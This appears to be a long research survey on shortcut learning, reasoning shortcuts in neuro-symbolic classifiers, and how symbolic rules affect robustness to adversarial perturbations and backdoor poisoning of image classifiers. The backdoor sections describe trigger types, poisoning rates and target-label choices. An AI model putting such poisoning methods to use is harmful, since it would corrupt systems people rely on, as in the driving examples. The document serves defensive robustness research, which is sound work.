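The learning rate, a training setting that controls how far each step changes a network's weights, can also affect which features the network relies on. Barsbey, Prieto and colleagues (2025), in *Large Learning Rates Simultaneously Achieve Robustness to Spurious Correlations and Compressibility*, found that large learning rates made networks rely more on core features across a range of datasets and network designs. The networks also kept more of their accuracy when the researchers removed some of the units.

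Barsbey and colleagues trace the effect to confident mistakes on examples that break the spurious correlation. The usual loss is −log p, where p is again the probability of the correct label. It is 0.7 when p is 50% but 4.6 when p is 1%, so a network that confidently follows the shortcut incurs a large loss on each counterexample. This presumably pushes it towards the core feature. The explanation only applies if the training data contains counterexamples, which made up between 2.5% and 10% of it in the main artificial datasets. A higher learning rate may therefore do little against a correlation that always holds in training.

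### Do these networks resist small perturbations better?

Sagawa and colleagues, Kirichenko and colleagues, and Gourabathina and colleagues report accuracy on different groups of images, but their main results do not include robust accuracy within a budget ε. We therefore have to infer from other evidence how these methods affect small-perturbation attacks.

Changing only the last layer is unlikely to improve robustness much. Standard networks lose nearly all their accuracy under strong attacks because small changes to the image can greatly change the features, and a new last layer would receive the same altered features. Removing a fragile spurious feature, such as a compression trace, would take away one target, but the core features that replace it may be equally fragile.

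Research on shape and texture comes closer to measuring both weaknesses. A network's shape bias is the share of images it classifies by shape when shape and texture indicate different classes, as in a picture of a cat with an elephant's skin. Kirichenko and colleagues compared ResNet-50s trained on ImageNet with ResNet-50s trained on Stylized ImageNet, which replaces the original textures with those of paintings.

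| Training | Shape bias | Ordinary accuracy | Accuracy on ImageNet-C |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 21.4% | 76.0% | 39.8% |
| Stylized ImageNet | 81.4% | 60.3% | 38.1% |
| Both | 34.7% | 74.6% | 45.7% |
| ImageNet, with the last layer retrained on Stylized ImageNet | 34.0% | 65.1% | 36.7% |

The network with by far the highest shape bias did slightly worse than the standard one on corrupted images, although its low ordinary accuracy may explain this. The last two networks had almost the same shape bias but differed by 9 points on those images. Shape bias therefore poorly predicts robustness even to noise and blur, which are weaker tests than attacks.

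There is evidence that adversarial training makes networks rely more on shape. *The shape and simplicity biases of adversarially robust ImageNet-trained CNNs* measured a fall in texture bias by a factor of about 2.7. This does not show the reverse, that learning to use shape makes a network resist attacks, because the network may recognise shapes through features that a small change can disrupt.

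Reducing a network's reliance on a large spurious feature could make some attacks easier, because such a feature can protect the network as long as it stays correlated with the label. The tint did this in Moayeri and colleagues' experiment.

The effect probably differs between groups. Kirichenko and colleagues found that a network's score for a Waterbirds image is roughly the sum of its scores for the bird and the background. Suppose the bird adds 1 to the score for the correct answer, and the background adds 0.5 if it matches the bird and subtracts 0.5 if it does not. The total is then 1.5 for matching images and 0.5 for the others, and the answer is correct when the total is above zero.

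| | Matching background | Opposite background |
|---|---|---|
| Score with the background | 1.5 | 0.5 |
| Score after removing its influence | 1.0 | 1.0 |

An attacker who can lower the score by 0.8 and one who can lower it by 1.2 both fool the original classifier only on opposite backgrounds. The weaker attacker never fools the corrected classifier, but the stronger one always does. With 95% matching backgrounds, as in the Waterbirds training set, the correction would raise average robust accuracy from 95% to 100% against the weaker attacker and lower it from 95% to 0% against the stronger one. This assumes that the correction does not change how far an attacker can move the score, which may not be true of real networks. To test this directly, researchers could attack the same network before and after the correction, at several attack strengths, and report robust accuracy separately for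 each group.

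## How do rule-based classifiers work, and can they learn shortcuts too?

Neuro-symbolic classifiers restrict what the label can depend on, whereas adversarial training and group DRO change how strongly a network relies on each feature. In a neuro-symbolic classifier, a neural network recognises named concepts in the input, such as a red light or a pedestrian, and explicit rules derive the label from them. The rules do not use the background, so it can affect the label only by changing which concepts the network outputs. In an ordinary network, any feature that predicts the label can affect the answer directly.

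How much this helps depends on whether the concepts match their names. Suppose the rule for Waterbirds were "a bird is a waterbird if it has webbed feet", and the network were trained only on the bird labels. A network that output "webbed feet" whenever it detected water would always follow the rule and classify most training images correctly, but its answers would depend entirely on the background.

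### From concept probabilities to a label

The best-known system of this kind is DeepProbLog, a programming language that combines neural networks with logical rules. Corallo, Conti and colleagues (2026), in *Does Reasoning Mitigate Backdoor Attacks?*, describe how it works:

1. The network takes an input, such as a photograph, and outputs a probability for each possible value of each concept.
2. The program works out which combinations of concept values lead to each label under the rules.
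3. It adds up the probabilities of those combinations to get the probability of the label.
4. During training, the gradient passes back through this calculation and adjusts the network so that the correct label becomes more probable.

No step requires anyone to label the concepts themselves. As a formula, the probability of label y for input x is

p(y | x) = (1/Z) Σ p(c | x), summed over every combination c that the rules K allow together with y

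The constant Z makes the probabilities of all the labels add up to 1. If each combination leads to exactly one label, Z is 1 and has no effect.

*Symbol Grounding in Neuro-Symbolic AI* (Marconato, Morettin and colleagues, 2025), an overview of the field, gives the example of a car that must stop if there is a red light or a pedestrian. Suppose the network assigns a probability of 0.9 to a red light and 0.2 to a pedestrian, and treats the two as independent.

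| Red light | Pedestrian | Probability | Label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | 0.9 × 0.2 = 0.18 | Stop |
| Yes | No | 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72 | Stop |
| No | Yes | 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.02 | Stop |
| No | No | 0.1 × 0.8 = 0.08 | Go |

The probability of "stop" is 0.18 + 0.72 + 0.02 = 0.92. If "stop" is the correct label, training adjusts the network to raise this probability. Raising the probability of a red light by 0.01 adds 0.008 to it, while raising that of a pedestrian by 0.01 adds only 0.001. Training therefore mostly strengthens the concept that the network already rates as more probable, even if the photograph shows a pedestrian and no red light.

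The number of combinations grows quickly, from 100 for two handwritten digits to 100,000 for five. DeepProbLog keeps the sum exact, rewriting it in a more compact form where possible. Scallop, another neuro-symbolic language, saves computation by keeping only the k most likely proofs of each answer, where a proof is a combination of concept values that leads to that answer. *On the Promise for Assurance of Differentiable Neurosymbolic Reasoning Paradigms* (Richards, Yaros and colleagues, 2025) describes this as partial coverage, in contrast to DeepProbLog's full coverage.

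A small k can change the answer. Suppose a network gives each of two digits a 60% chance of being 0 and a 40% chance of being 1. The sum is 0 with probability 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.36. It is 1 with probability 0.24 + 0.24 = 0.48, because either digit could be the 1. The full calculation therefore gives 1 as the answer. With k = 1, only one of the two proofs that the sum is 1 counts, so its probability drops to 0.24 and the answer becomes 0.

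### Other ways to combine concepts and rules

Some methods use the rules only during training. The Semantic Loss adds a penalty to the network's ordinary loss:

total loss = ordinary loss + μ · ( −log Σ p(c | x) )

The sum again covers the combinations that fit the correct label, and μ sets the strength of the penalty. The network predicts the label directly, alongside the concepts, and nothing checks its answer against the rules after training, so it may break them, especially on unfamiliar inputs. Logic Tensor Networks also train with a penalty, but they use fuzzy logic, in which a statement can be partly true, and they use the rules again when making a prediction.

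A concept bottleneck model predicts concepts, then turns them into a label using a learned weighted sum instead of fixed rules. It therefore usually needs some concept labels in training, as *A Neuro-Symbolic Benchmark Suite for Concept Quality and Reasoning Shortcuts* (Bortolotti, Marconato and colleagues, 2024) explains. *FFNSL* (Cunnington, Law and colleagues, 2021) learns explicit logical rules instead, from the outputs of networks that can already recognise the concepts.

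| System | What produces the label | Source of the rules |
|---|---|---|
| DeepProbLog | The rules, using every combination of concepts | People |
| Scallop | The rules, using the k likeliest proofs | People |
| Semantic Loss | The network itself | People, for training only |
| Concept bottleneck | A weighted sum of the concepts | Learned from data |
| FFNSL | Logical rules | Learned from data |

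### Reasoning shortcuts

Marconato, Vergari and colleagues (2023), in *Not All Neuro-Symbolic Concepts Are Created Equal*, define a reasoning shortcut as a way of assigning concepts that fits the training labels as well as possible but does not match the true concepts. The simplest example again uses XOR, which is 1 when two binary digits differ and 0 when they match. A network that sees pictures of two digits and learns only from their XOR could read every 0 as 1 and every 1 as 0, and still get every label right.

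| True digits | Network's reading | XOR: correct / predicted | AND: correct / predicted |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0 | 1, 1 | 0 / 0 | 0 / 1 |
| 0, 1 | 1, 0 | 1 / 1 | 0 / 0 |
| 1, 0 | 0, 1 | 1 / 1 | 0 / 0 |
| 1, 1 | 0, 0 | 0 / 0 | 1 / 0 |

The network scores 100% on the labels and 0% on the concepts, so further testing on XOR would not reveal the concept errors. If someone reuses the network with the rule AND, which gives 1 only when both digits are 1, it is right on only two of the four pairs.

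Similarly, if the car's network mistakes pedestrians for red lights, the car still stops whenever it should. Marconato and colleagues imagine installing the same network in an ambulance, with an extra rule that lets it ignore red lights in an emergency. The ambulance could then drive at people in the road. Even without the extra rule, the car would explain its decision incorrectly by reporting a red light where there was none.

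Unlike ordinary shortcuts, the XOR shortcut does not need a spurious correlation in the training data, because all four pairs can be equally common. As with reliance on backgrounds, the cause is that training rewards correct labels however the network reaches them. *Neuro-Symbolic Reasoning Shortcuts* (2023) shows that, in general, labels alone cannot identify the correct concepts. Using rules only as a penalty does not avoid the problem either. *Neuro-Symbolic Continual Learning* (2023) points out that DeepProbLog's rules affect the network exactly as the Semantic Loss, a penalty of this kind, does.

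### Counting the shortcuts

Four things determine which shortcuts are possible, according to the 2023 analysis by Marconato and colleagues: the rules, the combinations of concepts in the training data, the training objective and the design of the network. For a given task, they count the possible shortcuts by considering every way α of replacing the true concepts g with other concepts:

number of shortcuts = (number of α for which α(g) gives the same label as g, for every g in the training data) − 1

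The formula subtracts 1 because one of these α is the correct reading. It assumes that the image determines the concepts, the concepts determine the label, and the network always reads the same concepts in the same way.

For XOR, a network that reads both digits together could assign any of four pairs to each of the four true pairs, which gives 4⁴ = 256 possible readings. To keep the labels correct, it must read equal digits as equal and unequal digits as unequal. That leaves two choices for each true pair, or 2⁴ = 16 readings, of which 15 are shortcuts. If the network reads each digit separately with the same component, that component has only four options: read correctly, swap 0 and 1, always output 0, or always output 1. The last two always give an XOR of 0, which is wrong for unequal digits, so swapping is the only shortcut.

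The same formula gives the counts for AND and for the sum of the two digits, again with all four pairs in the training data.

| Rule | Shortcuts if the network reads both digits together | Shortcuts if it reads each digit separately |
|---|---|---|
| XOR | 15 | 1 |
| AND | 26 | 0 |
| Sum | 3 | 0 |

AND has the most shortcuts in the first column because three of the four pairs have the label 0, and a network can confuse those three in 3³ = 27 ways. None of these shortcuts remain when the network reads the digits separately.

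For networks that read each input separately, Wang and colleagues found a simple test in 2023, which the 2025 overview by Marconato and colleagues explains. The test is to put the same value in every position of a rule and check whether different values give different labels. The sum passes because 0 + 0 and 1 + 1 differ, while XOR fails because both pairs give 0. If a rule with k inputs passes, the error on concepts is at most roughly the k-th root of the error on labels. With two digits, a label error of 1% could therefore accompany a concept error of around 10%. If the rule fails, the labels can all be right while the concepts are all wrong.

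Gaps in the training data can create shortcuts even for a rule that passes. Suppose a network learns addition from only two examples, 4 + 5 = 9 and 3 + 2 = 5. It could read 4 as 3, 5 as 6, 3 as 1 and 2 as 4, and both sums would still be right. Adding 5 + 5 = 10 and 5 + 3 = 8 removes every shortcut. The first new sum determines the value of 5, which then determines 4 and 3, and the value of 3 determines 2.

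Counting by hand soon becomes impractical. Bortolotti and colleagues wrote a program, countrss, that turns the question into a logical formula and estimates how many solutions the formula has. It can therefore reveal shortcuts before anyone trains a network. *Constraint-Based Analysis of Reasoning Shortcuts in Neurosymbolic Learning* (2026) instead examines whether a set of constraints allows any shortcuts, and how much computation it takes to find out.

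### Do networks learn them in practice?

Training may not find a shortcut even when one is possible, but it often did in 2023 experiments by Marconato and colleagues. They trained DeepProbLog, the Semantic Loss and Logic Tensor Networks on the XOR of three binary digits until they had 30 runs of each that predicted the labels almost perfectly. All 90 of these runs had learned a shortcut, even though the training data contained every combination of digits. On the sum of two handwritten digits, again with every combination in the training data, between 83% and 100% of runs learned a shortcut, depending on the method.

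Making the networks read each digit separately reduced these figures to zero. Swapping 0 and 1 in all three digits changes their XOR, so the labels rule out that shortcut. With only two digits, the labels would not rule it out, because the swap would leave the XOR unchanged.

Reading the digits separately was not enough when the training data had gaps. In MNIST-EvenOdd, the task is again addition, but the training set has only 16 of the 100 possible pairs of digits, eight with two even digits and eight with two odd ones. On the F1 score, which combines missed cases and false alarms into a number from 0 to 100, the three methods scored between 85 and 99 for the sums but below 1 for the digits.

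They then tried three remedies. The first gives the network labels for the concepts, which here are the digits. The second adds an entropy term that rewards the network for using all the concept values about equally often. The third requires a second network to reconstruct the picture from the concepts and a description of the handwriting. The table gives F1 scores for the digits.

| Remedy | DeepProbLog | Semantic Loss | Logic Tensor Networks |
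|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.3 |
| Concept labels | 0.1 | 21.5 | 0.2 |
| Concept labels and reconstruction | 1.9 | 61.5 | 0.2 |
| Concept labels and entropy | 88.0 | 41.5 | 98.6 |
| All three | 96.2 | 47.2 | 98.5 |

Concept labels for every combination should in theory rule out every reading but the correct one, so the labels here were presumably too few or had too little weight in training. No single remedy worked for all three methods, and the best combination of remedies varied by method.

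The results on real driving scenes were less clear. BDD-OIA contains dashcam images with 21 yes-or-no concepts and four possible actions, such as stopping or turning left. DeepProbLog scored 71.4 on the actions but only 39.4 on the concepts. When concept labels were added in training, it scored 68.2 on the actions and 60.5 on the concepts. Not all of the remaining error comes from shortcuts, since a network trained on the concept labels alone scored 60.3 on them. A version of the concept bottleneck scored 70.8 on the actions and 62.1 on the concepts, so on this task the fixed rules gave no clear advantage over a learned weighted sum.

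### What rsbench measures

Label accuracy on the original task cannot reveal a reasoning shortcut, so testing for one requires checking the concepts or changing the task. Bortolotti and colleagues built rsbench to do both. Its tasks include arithmetic with handwritten digits, logical puzzles about shapes and colours, and decisions in real and computer-generated traffic scenes. For most tasks, it can generate test sets with combinations that were missing from training. It also measures how well a network recognises each concept, if the test images have concept labels.

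One of its measures, concept collapse, shows whether a network merges different concepts:

collapse = 1 − (number of concept combinations the network ever reports) / (number of possible combinations)

If a network labels both pairs of equal digits as 0, 0 and both pairs of unequal digits as 0, 1, it uses two of the four possible combinations and has a collapse of 0.5. The network that swaps 0 and 1 uses all four, so its collapse is 0 even though it gets every digit wrong. A low collapse therefore doesn't prove that the concepts are right.

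rsbench also covers concept bottlenecks and ordinary networks, whose concepts it has to extract from their internal activity. Bortolotti and colleagues found that none of the types they tested learned good concepts reliably. A wrong concept may also have a cost in security: Richards and colleagues found that models with visible shortcuts were easier to attack than equally accurate ones.

### Concept labels and shared tasks

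Labelling concepts is the most direct remedy, but ruling out every shortcut may require labels for every combination of concepts, and 21 yes-or-no concepts have over two million combinations. Vision-language models could supply labels cheaply, though the overview by Marconato and colleagues cites 2025 studies in which such models got even basic visual concepts wrong.

A few well-chosen labelled examples may be enough to prevent shortcuts. In 2025, Andolfi and Giunchiglia proposed comparing each input with a prototype, the average of a few labelled examples of a concept in the network's internal representation. If the examples of each concept form their own cluster there, one labelled example per concept leaves no more shortcuts than full labelling does. *Soft Symbol Grounding for Prototypical Concepts* (2026) applies the idea to MNIST-EvenOdd, where one labelled picture of each digit is enough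 to determine the correct reading. According to the overview, both prototypes and full concept labels prevented shortcuts in tests with digits and simple shapes, but neither did so on BDD-OIA. This may be because pedestrians and obstacles vary much more in appearance than digits.

Another remedy is to train one network on several tasks that use the same concepts, so that a shortcut has to satisfy the rules of every task. In the 2023 experiments, networks trained only on the sums of a few pairs of digits had a concept score of about 0. Those trained only on the products scored between 38 and 78, and those trained on both scored above 98.

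The tasks have to be chosen carefully. Suppose a network learns from the pairs 4, 5 and 3, 2, and must predict both the sum and whether the first digit is larger. It could read 4 as 3, 5 as 6, 3 as 4 and 2 as 1, and still get every answer right. The overview recommends using the sum and the product instead. These determine which digits are in each pair but not their order, so the network could still read 4 as 5 and 5 as 4. The overview is therefore not quite right that only the correct reading of the two pairs remains, and the network would need further pairs.

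Changing how the rules connect to the network can also help. In *Differentiable Logic Programming to Mitigate Reasoning Shortcuts in Neurosymbolic Systems*, Takemura and Inoue (2026) put the rules and constraints into a single matrix that the network can train through. They found that design choices of this kind strongly affect how well a system avoids shortcuts.

### Expressing uncertainty about concepts

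If nobody can remove a shortcut, the classifier can at least indicate which concepts are unreliable. Ordinary neuro-symbolic classifiers tend to be confident even in wrong concepts. BEARS, a method Marconato and colleagues introduced in 2024, trains several networks on the same task, usually five to ten, encourages them to find different solutions, and averages their concept probabilities. In the driving example, one network might label every pedestrian a red light and another might do the reverse, so the average is uncertain about both. The networks agree about green lights because the rules do not allow them to confuse green lights with anything else.

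For the digits 1, 0 in the XOR task, averaging the correct reading and the swapped one gives the pairs (1, 0) and (0, 1) a probability of 50% each. Both have an XOR of 1, so the classifier gives the correct label a probability of 100% while still showing that the digits are uncertain. A single network that treats the digits as independent cannot represent this. If it gives each digit a 50% chance of being 1, all four pairs have a probability of 25%, and the correct label has only 50%. Training for accurate labels therefore leads it to assign high probability to one of the two readings, which may be the wrong one. Van Krieken and colleagues proved in 2025 that most rules cause this problem for networks that treat concepts as independent.

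NeSyDM, which van Krieken and colleagues published in 2026, uses a single network to avoid the problem. It starts with every concept hidden and fills them in over several steps, so that later concepts can depend on earlier ones. In tests, it did at least as well as BEARS at matching its confidence to its accuracy and at recognising concepts in unfamiliar data. People can use either method to decide which concepts to label first, but neither method corrects the concepts. Choosing labels this way with BEARS improved the concepts using fewer labels than standard DeepProbLog needed.

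### When the rules are learned too

Concept bottlenecks can learn a wrong rule as well as wrong concepts. With AND as a fixed rule, a network that reads each digit separately has no shortcuts. If it can also learn the rule, it could read 0 as 1 and 1 as 0, then answer 1 only when it reads two 0s, which gives the correct answer for every pair. This is harmless if someone notices and swaps the names back.

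Renaming cannot repair other combinations of wrong concepts and rules. In their overview, Marconato and colleagues describe a model that must say whether the sum of two digits is odd, but never sees an even digit followed by an odd one in training. The model could reduce each digit to 0 if it is even and 1 if it is odd, then subtract the second from the first. This gives the right answer on all the training pairs, but −1 on the unseen pairs. The concepts are wrong because the model reads every digit as 0 or 1, and the rule is wrong because it subtracts instead of adding. Labels for the digits would expose the wrong concepts, but Marconato and colleagues warn that a model with accurate concepts may still learn the wrong rule.

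## Do symbolic rules make a classifier harder to fool?

An attacker cannot corrupt the symbolic rules in a neuro-symbolic classifier by altering the input. For example, if a program adds two handwritten digits, changing the picture of them will not make it add incorrectly. But the program adds whatever digits a neural network recognises in the picture, and that network may be as easy to fool as any other. Two studies measured the overall effect by comparing neuro-symbolic classifiers with neural ones that use the same network to process the input.

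### Small perturbations

Richards and colleagues compared such pairs on six tasks. In the digit tasks, the neural classifier had a second, smaller network that learned to turn the output of the first into an answer. The neuro-symbolic classifier had a program in its place, written in Scallop, which counts only the k most likely proofs of each answer. The attacker used PGD and had full access to both classifiers, including the rules. The measure was

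attack success rate = (accuracy before the attack − accuracy under attack) / accuracy before the attack

The attack success rate is the share of a classifier's original accuracy that the attack removes, so a classifier that falls from 80% to 60% accuracy has a rate of 25%. A poor classifier can therefore have a low rate and still make more mistakes under attack than a good one.

| Task | Accuracy, neural | Accuracy, with rules | Attack success, neural | Attack success, with rules |
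|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sum of two digits | 98.4% | 98.6% | 8.0% | 4.5–4.9% |
| Sum of three digits | 97.5% | 97.8% | 18.1% | 6.6–6.7% |
| Sum of five digits | 28.3% | 96.3–96.8% | 99.1% | 10.4–11.3% |
| How many of five digits are 3 or 4 | 97.5% | 98.1–98.5% | 31.4% | 7.1–9.0% |
| CIFAR-10 photographs | 77.2% | 70.8–71.5% | 97.2% | 94.3–97.3% |
| Leaf identification | 86.3% | 80.9–85.0% | 60.0% | 67.9–78.6% |
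| Spoken words | 86.2% | 84.8–87.7% | 66.4% | 81.0–86.9% |
| Pathfinder | 72.6% | 72.7–73.4% | 71.3% | 97.1–99.0% |

The ranges cover versions with different values of k. The ℓ∞ budget was 0.03 for most of the images, but 2/255 for the leaves and 0.001 for the recordings, so the rates in different rows are not directly comparable.

Rules clearly helped with arithmetic. On sums of three digits, the two classifiers were about equally accurate before the attack, but the neural one fell to 80% and the rule-based one only to 91%. This is probably because an attacker can exploit mistakes in the neural classifier's learned addition as well as in its digit recognition. Sums of five digits exaggerate the benefit, because the neural classifier never learned that task properly. Counting 3s and 4s is a fairer test because both classifiers did well on it. There, the gap between their attack success rates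 grew from about 2 percentage points with two digits to more than 22 with five.

The advantage was larger when training data was scarce. With 5% of the data for three-digit sums, the rule-based classifier reached 91.7% accuracy, and attacks removed 11.5% of it. The neural classifier reached 17.8% accuracy, and attacks removed 72.4% of it.

On CIFAR-10, the rules made little difference, and both kinds of classifier kept only about 2% to 4% accuracy under attack. The rules identified each class by a combination of 11 concepts, such as "has wheels" and "is mammal". Many classes differed in only one concept, so an attacker who could change that concept could change the answer. For example, only antlers distinguished a deer from a horse, and only a trailer distinguished a truck from a car.

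For leaves, the concepts were shape, margin and texture, and for spoken words they were phonemes, the sounds that make up a word. Here the rules made attacks more successful. Under attack, the neural classifier kept 35% accuracy on the leaves and 29% on the words, compared with at most 26% and 16% for the rule-based versions. Perhaps the rules helped little on these tasks because they only described the categories, whereas in arithmetic they replaced a calculation the network would otherwise have had to learn. When Richards and colleagues reduced k to 1 at test time, attack success rates changed by less than half a percentage point, so the value of k did not explain the differences.

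### The Pathfinder shortcut

Each Pathfinder picture contains two dots and several curves, and the task is to say whether a curve connects the dots. The rule-based classifier's network estimates whether there is a dot at each of 1,024 positions and whether each of 1,984 pairs of neighbouring positions is connected. A program then looks for a path from one dot to the other.

When Richards and colleagues plotted these estimates, they found that the network drew much the same pattern on every picture instead of marking the real dots and curves. It controlled the program's answer by switching a single dot on or off, which is a reasoning shortcut. Attacks removed nearly all of this classifier's accuracy, compared with 71% of the neural classifier's.

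The two classifiers had the same accuracy and the same convolutional network, but the one with a known shortcut was easier to attack, which suggests a link between shortcuts and adversarial vulnerability. A plausible explanation is that an attacker can change that classifier's answer by altering only its estimate for one dot, rather than erasing or redrawing a whole path. Shah and colleagues' networks were fragile for a similar reason, as they relied on one feature when they could have used many.

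However, the classifiers also differed in their final layers, and the study included no rule-based version without the shortcut for comparison. Rules also increased attack success on leaves and spoken words, where the study reported no such shortcut, so some of the gap on Pathfinder may have another cause. The neural classifier may also have used a shortcut that went unseen because it produced no dots or paths to plot.

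We also can't tell from the single dot how the network reached its answer. It could have traced the real curves and used the dot to pass on the result, or relied on a spurious feature of the pictures. One task is enough to show that two equally accurate classifiers can differ greatly in robustness, and that inspecting their concepts may give a warning. To test whether the shortcut caused the vulnerability, researchers could train the same rule-based classifier with labels for the real dots and curves, check that the shortcut is gone, and repeat the attack.

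### Backdoors and reachable answers

Corallo and colleagues studied backdoors, which let them create a spurious correlation of known strength and observe how it interacted with the rules. They compared DeepProbLog with a neural classifier that shared its image network. In the arithmetic tasks, each example paired a picture of a digit with a known number from 0 to 9, and the classifier had to add or multiply them. The attacker could add a trigger to the picture but could not change the known number or the rules.

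The researchers put a trigger on 10% of the training examples and changed their labels to a target, such as 13. They tried four triggers: a small patch, a slight warping of the picture, a change to its frequency components, and a faint reflection. To calculate the attack success rate, they took the test examples that the classifier got right without the trigger and whose correct answer was not already the target, then measured how often adding the trigger produced the target. Richards and colleagues instead counted any loss of accuracy.

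The rules limit how often such an attack can succeed. Suppose the trigger makes the network read every digit as z. If c is the known number and K(z, c) is the answer that the rules derive, the highest possible success rate for a target t is

R(t) = max over z of the share of examples for which K(z, c) = t

Corallo and colleagues call this the target's reachability. Under addition, reading every digit as 7 gives 13 only when the known number is 6, which happens in about one example in ten. No other digit gives 13 more often, so the limit is about 10%. Under multiplication, reading every digit as 0 always gives 0, so the limit for a target of 0 is 100%. The limit for a target of 13 is 0%, because no two digits multiply to 13.

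The table gives the highest average success rate that any of the four triggers achieved.

| Task | Target | Reachability | With rules | Neural |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Addition | 13 | 10.5% | 10.1% | 99.9% |
| Multiplication | 0 | 100% | 99.9% | 99.9% |
| Multiplication | 13 | 0% | 0% | 89.4% |
| Multiplication | 24 | 10.2% | 10.0% | 89.6% |
| Clothing | Bag | 81.2% | 81.6% | 99.9% |
| Clothing | Ankle boot | 56.6% | 56.7% | 99.9% |
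| Driving | Stop | 100% | 98.4% | 97.9% |
| Driving | Forward and stop | 0% | 0% | 99.7% |

The results closely follow the limits. Two slightly exceed them, probably because of small differences between test samples. The frequency trigger failed on both arithmetic tasks even against the neural classifier, so its failure there is not evidence for or against the rules.

In the clothing task, the network identified an item in a picture, and the rules required that item to suit the same season as a second, known item and to go on a different part of the body. A bag is compatible with every category except another bag, which made it an easy target label, while a T-shirt was compatible with fewer categories. With a small patch as the trigger, an attack targeting "T-shirt" succeeded at least 99.7% of the time when the second item was compatible and never when it was not.

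In the driving task, all 21 concepts came from the picture, so there was no known item that the attacker couldn't influence. The rules could therefore only exclude combinations of actions that were never valid, such as "forward and stop". An attacker who wanted to cause a crash would aim for "forward", and the best attack on that target succeeded 97.3% of the time.

Rules also gave little protection against untargeted attacks, in which any wrong answer counts as a success. The researchers changed each poisoned label to the next one in order. Excluding the frequency trigger, which failed, attacks on addition succeeded between 83% and 93% of the time with rules and between 56% and 98% without them. A network can satisfy both the rules of addition and most of the altered labels by reading one digit as one higher, so that 5 + 8 becomes 6 + 8. On clothing, rules reduced the success rate from about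 98% to between 74% and 78%, and on driving they hardly changed it.

Multiplication was the exception. The warping trigger's success rate was 83% against the neural classifier but 0.6% with rules, and the reflection trigger's fell from 91% to 13%. Corallo and colleagues attribute this to the large number of possible answers. The altered labels were also often impossible to produce. For example, if the label for 5 × 7 is changed from 35 to 36, no digit multiplied by 7 gives the new label. An attacker who changed it to 42, which is 6 × 7, would presumably do better.

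In all these tasks, the rules acted only after the network had learned the trigger. Pictures with the trigger formed a separate cluster in DeepProbLog's network when only 1% of the training data was poisoned, earlier than in the neural classifier. Reusing that network with different rules might therefore make the backdoor effective again. In the study, the attacker could also change only the final labels. If the training data included labels for the concepts, an attacker might alter those too and teach the network errors that are consistent with the rules.

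### Spreading and correcting errors

Rules can also make an attack worse. *Does Symbolic Knowledge Prevent Adversarial Fooling?* (Teso, 2020) gives an example with two handwritten digits from 1 to 4 that must add up to 5. The first picture is a clear 1. The second is a 4 so unclear that the network gives each digit a probability of about 25%, with a very slight preference for 4. The network gets both digits right without the rule, but gives the pair a probability of only 23%. The rule raises this to 90%, because a 1 can only go with a 4.

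Now suppose an attacker alters the first picture so that the network gives it a 90% chance of being 2 and a 10% chance of being 1. Without the rule, the classifier answers 2 and 4, and only the first digit is wrong. With the rule, it answers 2 and 3, because a 2 can only go with a 3. Both digits are now wrong, although the attacker changed only one picture, and the classifier is 90% confident in them.

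The same rule would correct the error caused by the attack if the second picture were clear. Suppose the network gave that picture a 97% chance of being 4 and each other digit a 1% chance. The pair 1 and 4 would have a weight of 0.1 × 0.97 = 0.097, and the pair 2 and 3 a weight of 0.9 × 0.01 = 0.009. The classifier would choose 1 and 4, with a probability of about 92%. A rule can therefore correct an error if the other concepts provide strong evidence against it, but otherwise spreads the error.

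Chen and Zhao (2025), in *Understanding and Improving Adversarial Robustness of Neural Probabilistic Circuits*, designed a two-stage classifier. Neural networks recognise attributes of a picture, such as the colour, shape and symbol of a traffic sign, and a separate probability model uses them to work out the class. They proved that the class probabilities can shift by no more than the sum of the shifts in the attribute probabilities, so the second stage adds no weakness of its own, but it doesn't remove weaknesses in the first.

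Their improved version works like an error-correcting code. A no-entry sign is red and round and has a bar. If an attack makes the red look blue, the result may be a combination that no real sign has, and the classifier treats it as a damaged version of the nearest sign. If any two classes differ in at least d attributes, this method can tolerate errors in up to

r = ⌊(d − 1)/2⌋

attributes, where the brackets mean rounding down. When d is 3, the classifier can correct one wrong attribute, and when d is 5, it can correct two.

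In one test, each image contained five digits, and Chen and Zhao used only combinations that differed from one another in all five positions. They attacked the recognition of one digit with an ℓ∞ budget of 0.11. Accuracy stayed above 80% with error correction but fell below 40% without it. This benefit depends on the restricted set of combinations. In ordinary addition, changing one digit always changes the sum, so combinations with different sums can differ in only one position (d = 1), and the method can correct nothing. The attacks targeted individual attributes, and an attacker who targeted the final class directly might do more damage.

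On traffic signs, error correction brought almost no benefit, probably because of spurious correlations. Every diamond-shaped sign in the training data was white, so a network trained to recognise white could use the shape instead. When Chen and Zhao attacked one attribute, the networks also became much worse at recognising the others. A single attack therefore produced several wrong attributes, and the method could correct only one.

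This is some of the most direct evidence that a spurious correlation can make a classifier easier to attack. The evidence is incomplete because the attributes came from the same small picture, and a change meant to affect colour might disrupt the recognition of shape even if the two were uncorrelated. Adversarial training on randomly chosen attributes reduced the spread of errors, but it probably also made the networks more robust in general.

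A better test would break the correlation in the training data and leave everything else unchanged. *Attack logics, not outputs* (2026) describes a dataset that would suit this test. It has 7,227 artificial traffic signs that mix shapes, colours and symbols, whether or not real signs combine them that way, and includes a blue, diamond-shaped stop sign. A network trained on these pictures cannot learn to recognise octagons just by detecting the word "STOP".

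### Traffic-sign rules as a defence

Sarvestani, Schmidt and Roohi (2026), in *NeuroShield*, used rules about traffic signs only during training. Their network predicts the sign and, separately, attributes such as its shape and colour. The main penalty grows when the network is confident about the sign but not about the attributes that the sign should have:

penalty = −log min( 1, product of the attribute probabilities / probability of the sign )

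If the network assigns probabilities of 0.9 to "stop sign", 0.9 to "red" and 0.5 to "octagon", the ratio is 0.45/0.9 = 0.5 and the penalty is 0.69. The penalty would be zero if the network assigned both attributes a probability of 1. The full version also gives each attribute an adjustable weight.

The researchers tested the method against PGD and the fast gradient sign method (FGSM), a weaker attack that takes a single step, both with an ℓ∞ budget of 8/255.

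| Training | Ordinary accuracy | Under FGSM | Under PGD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 98.7% | 36.7% | 25.5% |
| Rules only | 97.9% | 38.3% | 19.9% |
| FGSM only | 96.5% | 45.0% | 35.0% |
| FGSM and rules | 98.2% | 63.1% | 42.7% |
| PGD only | 4.5% | 43.6% | 38.7% |
| PGD and rules | 98.5% | 65.8% | 56.0% |

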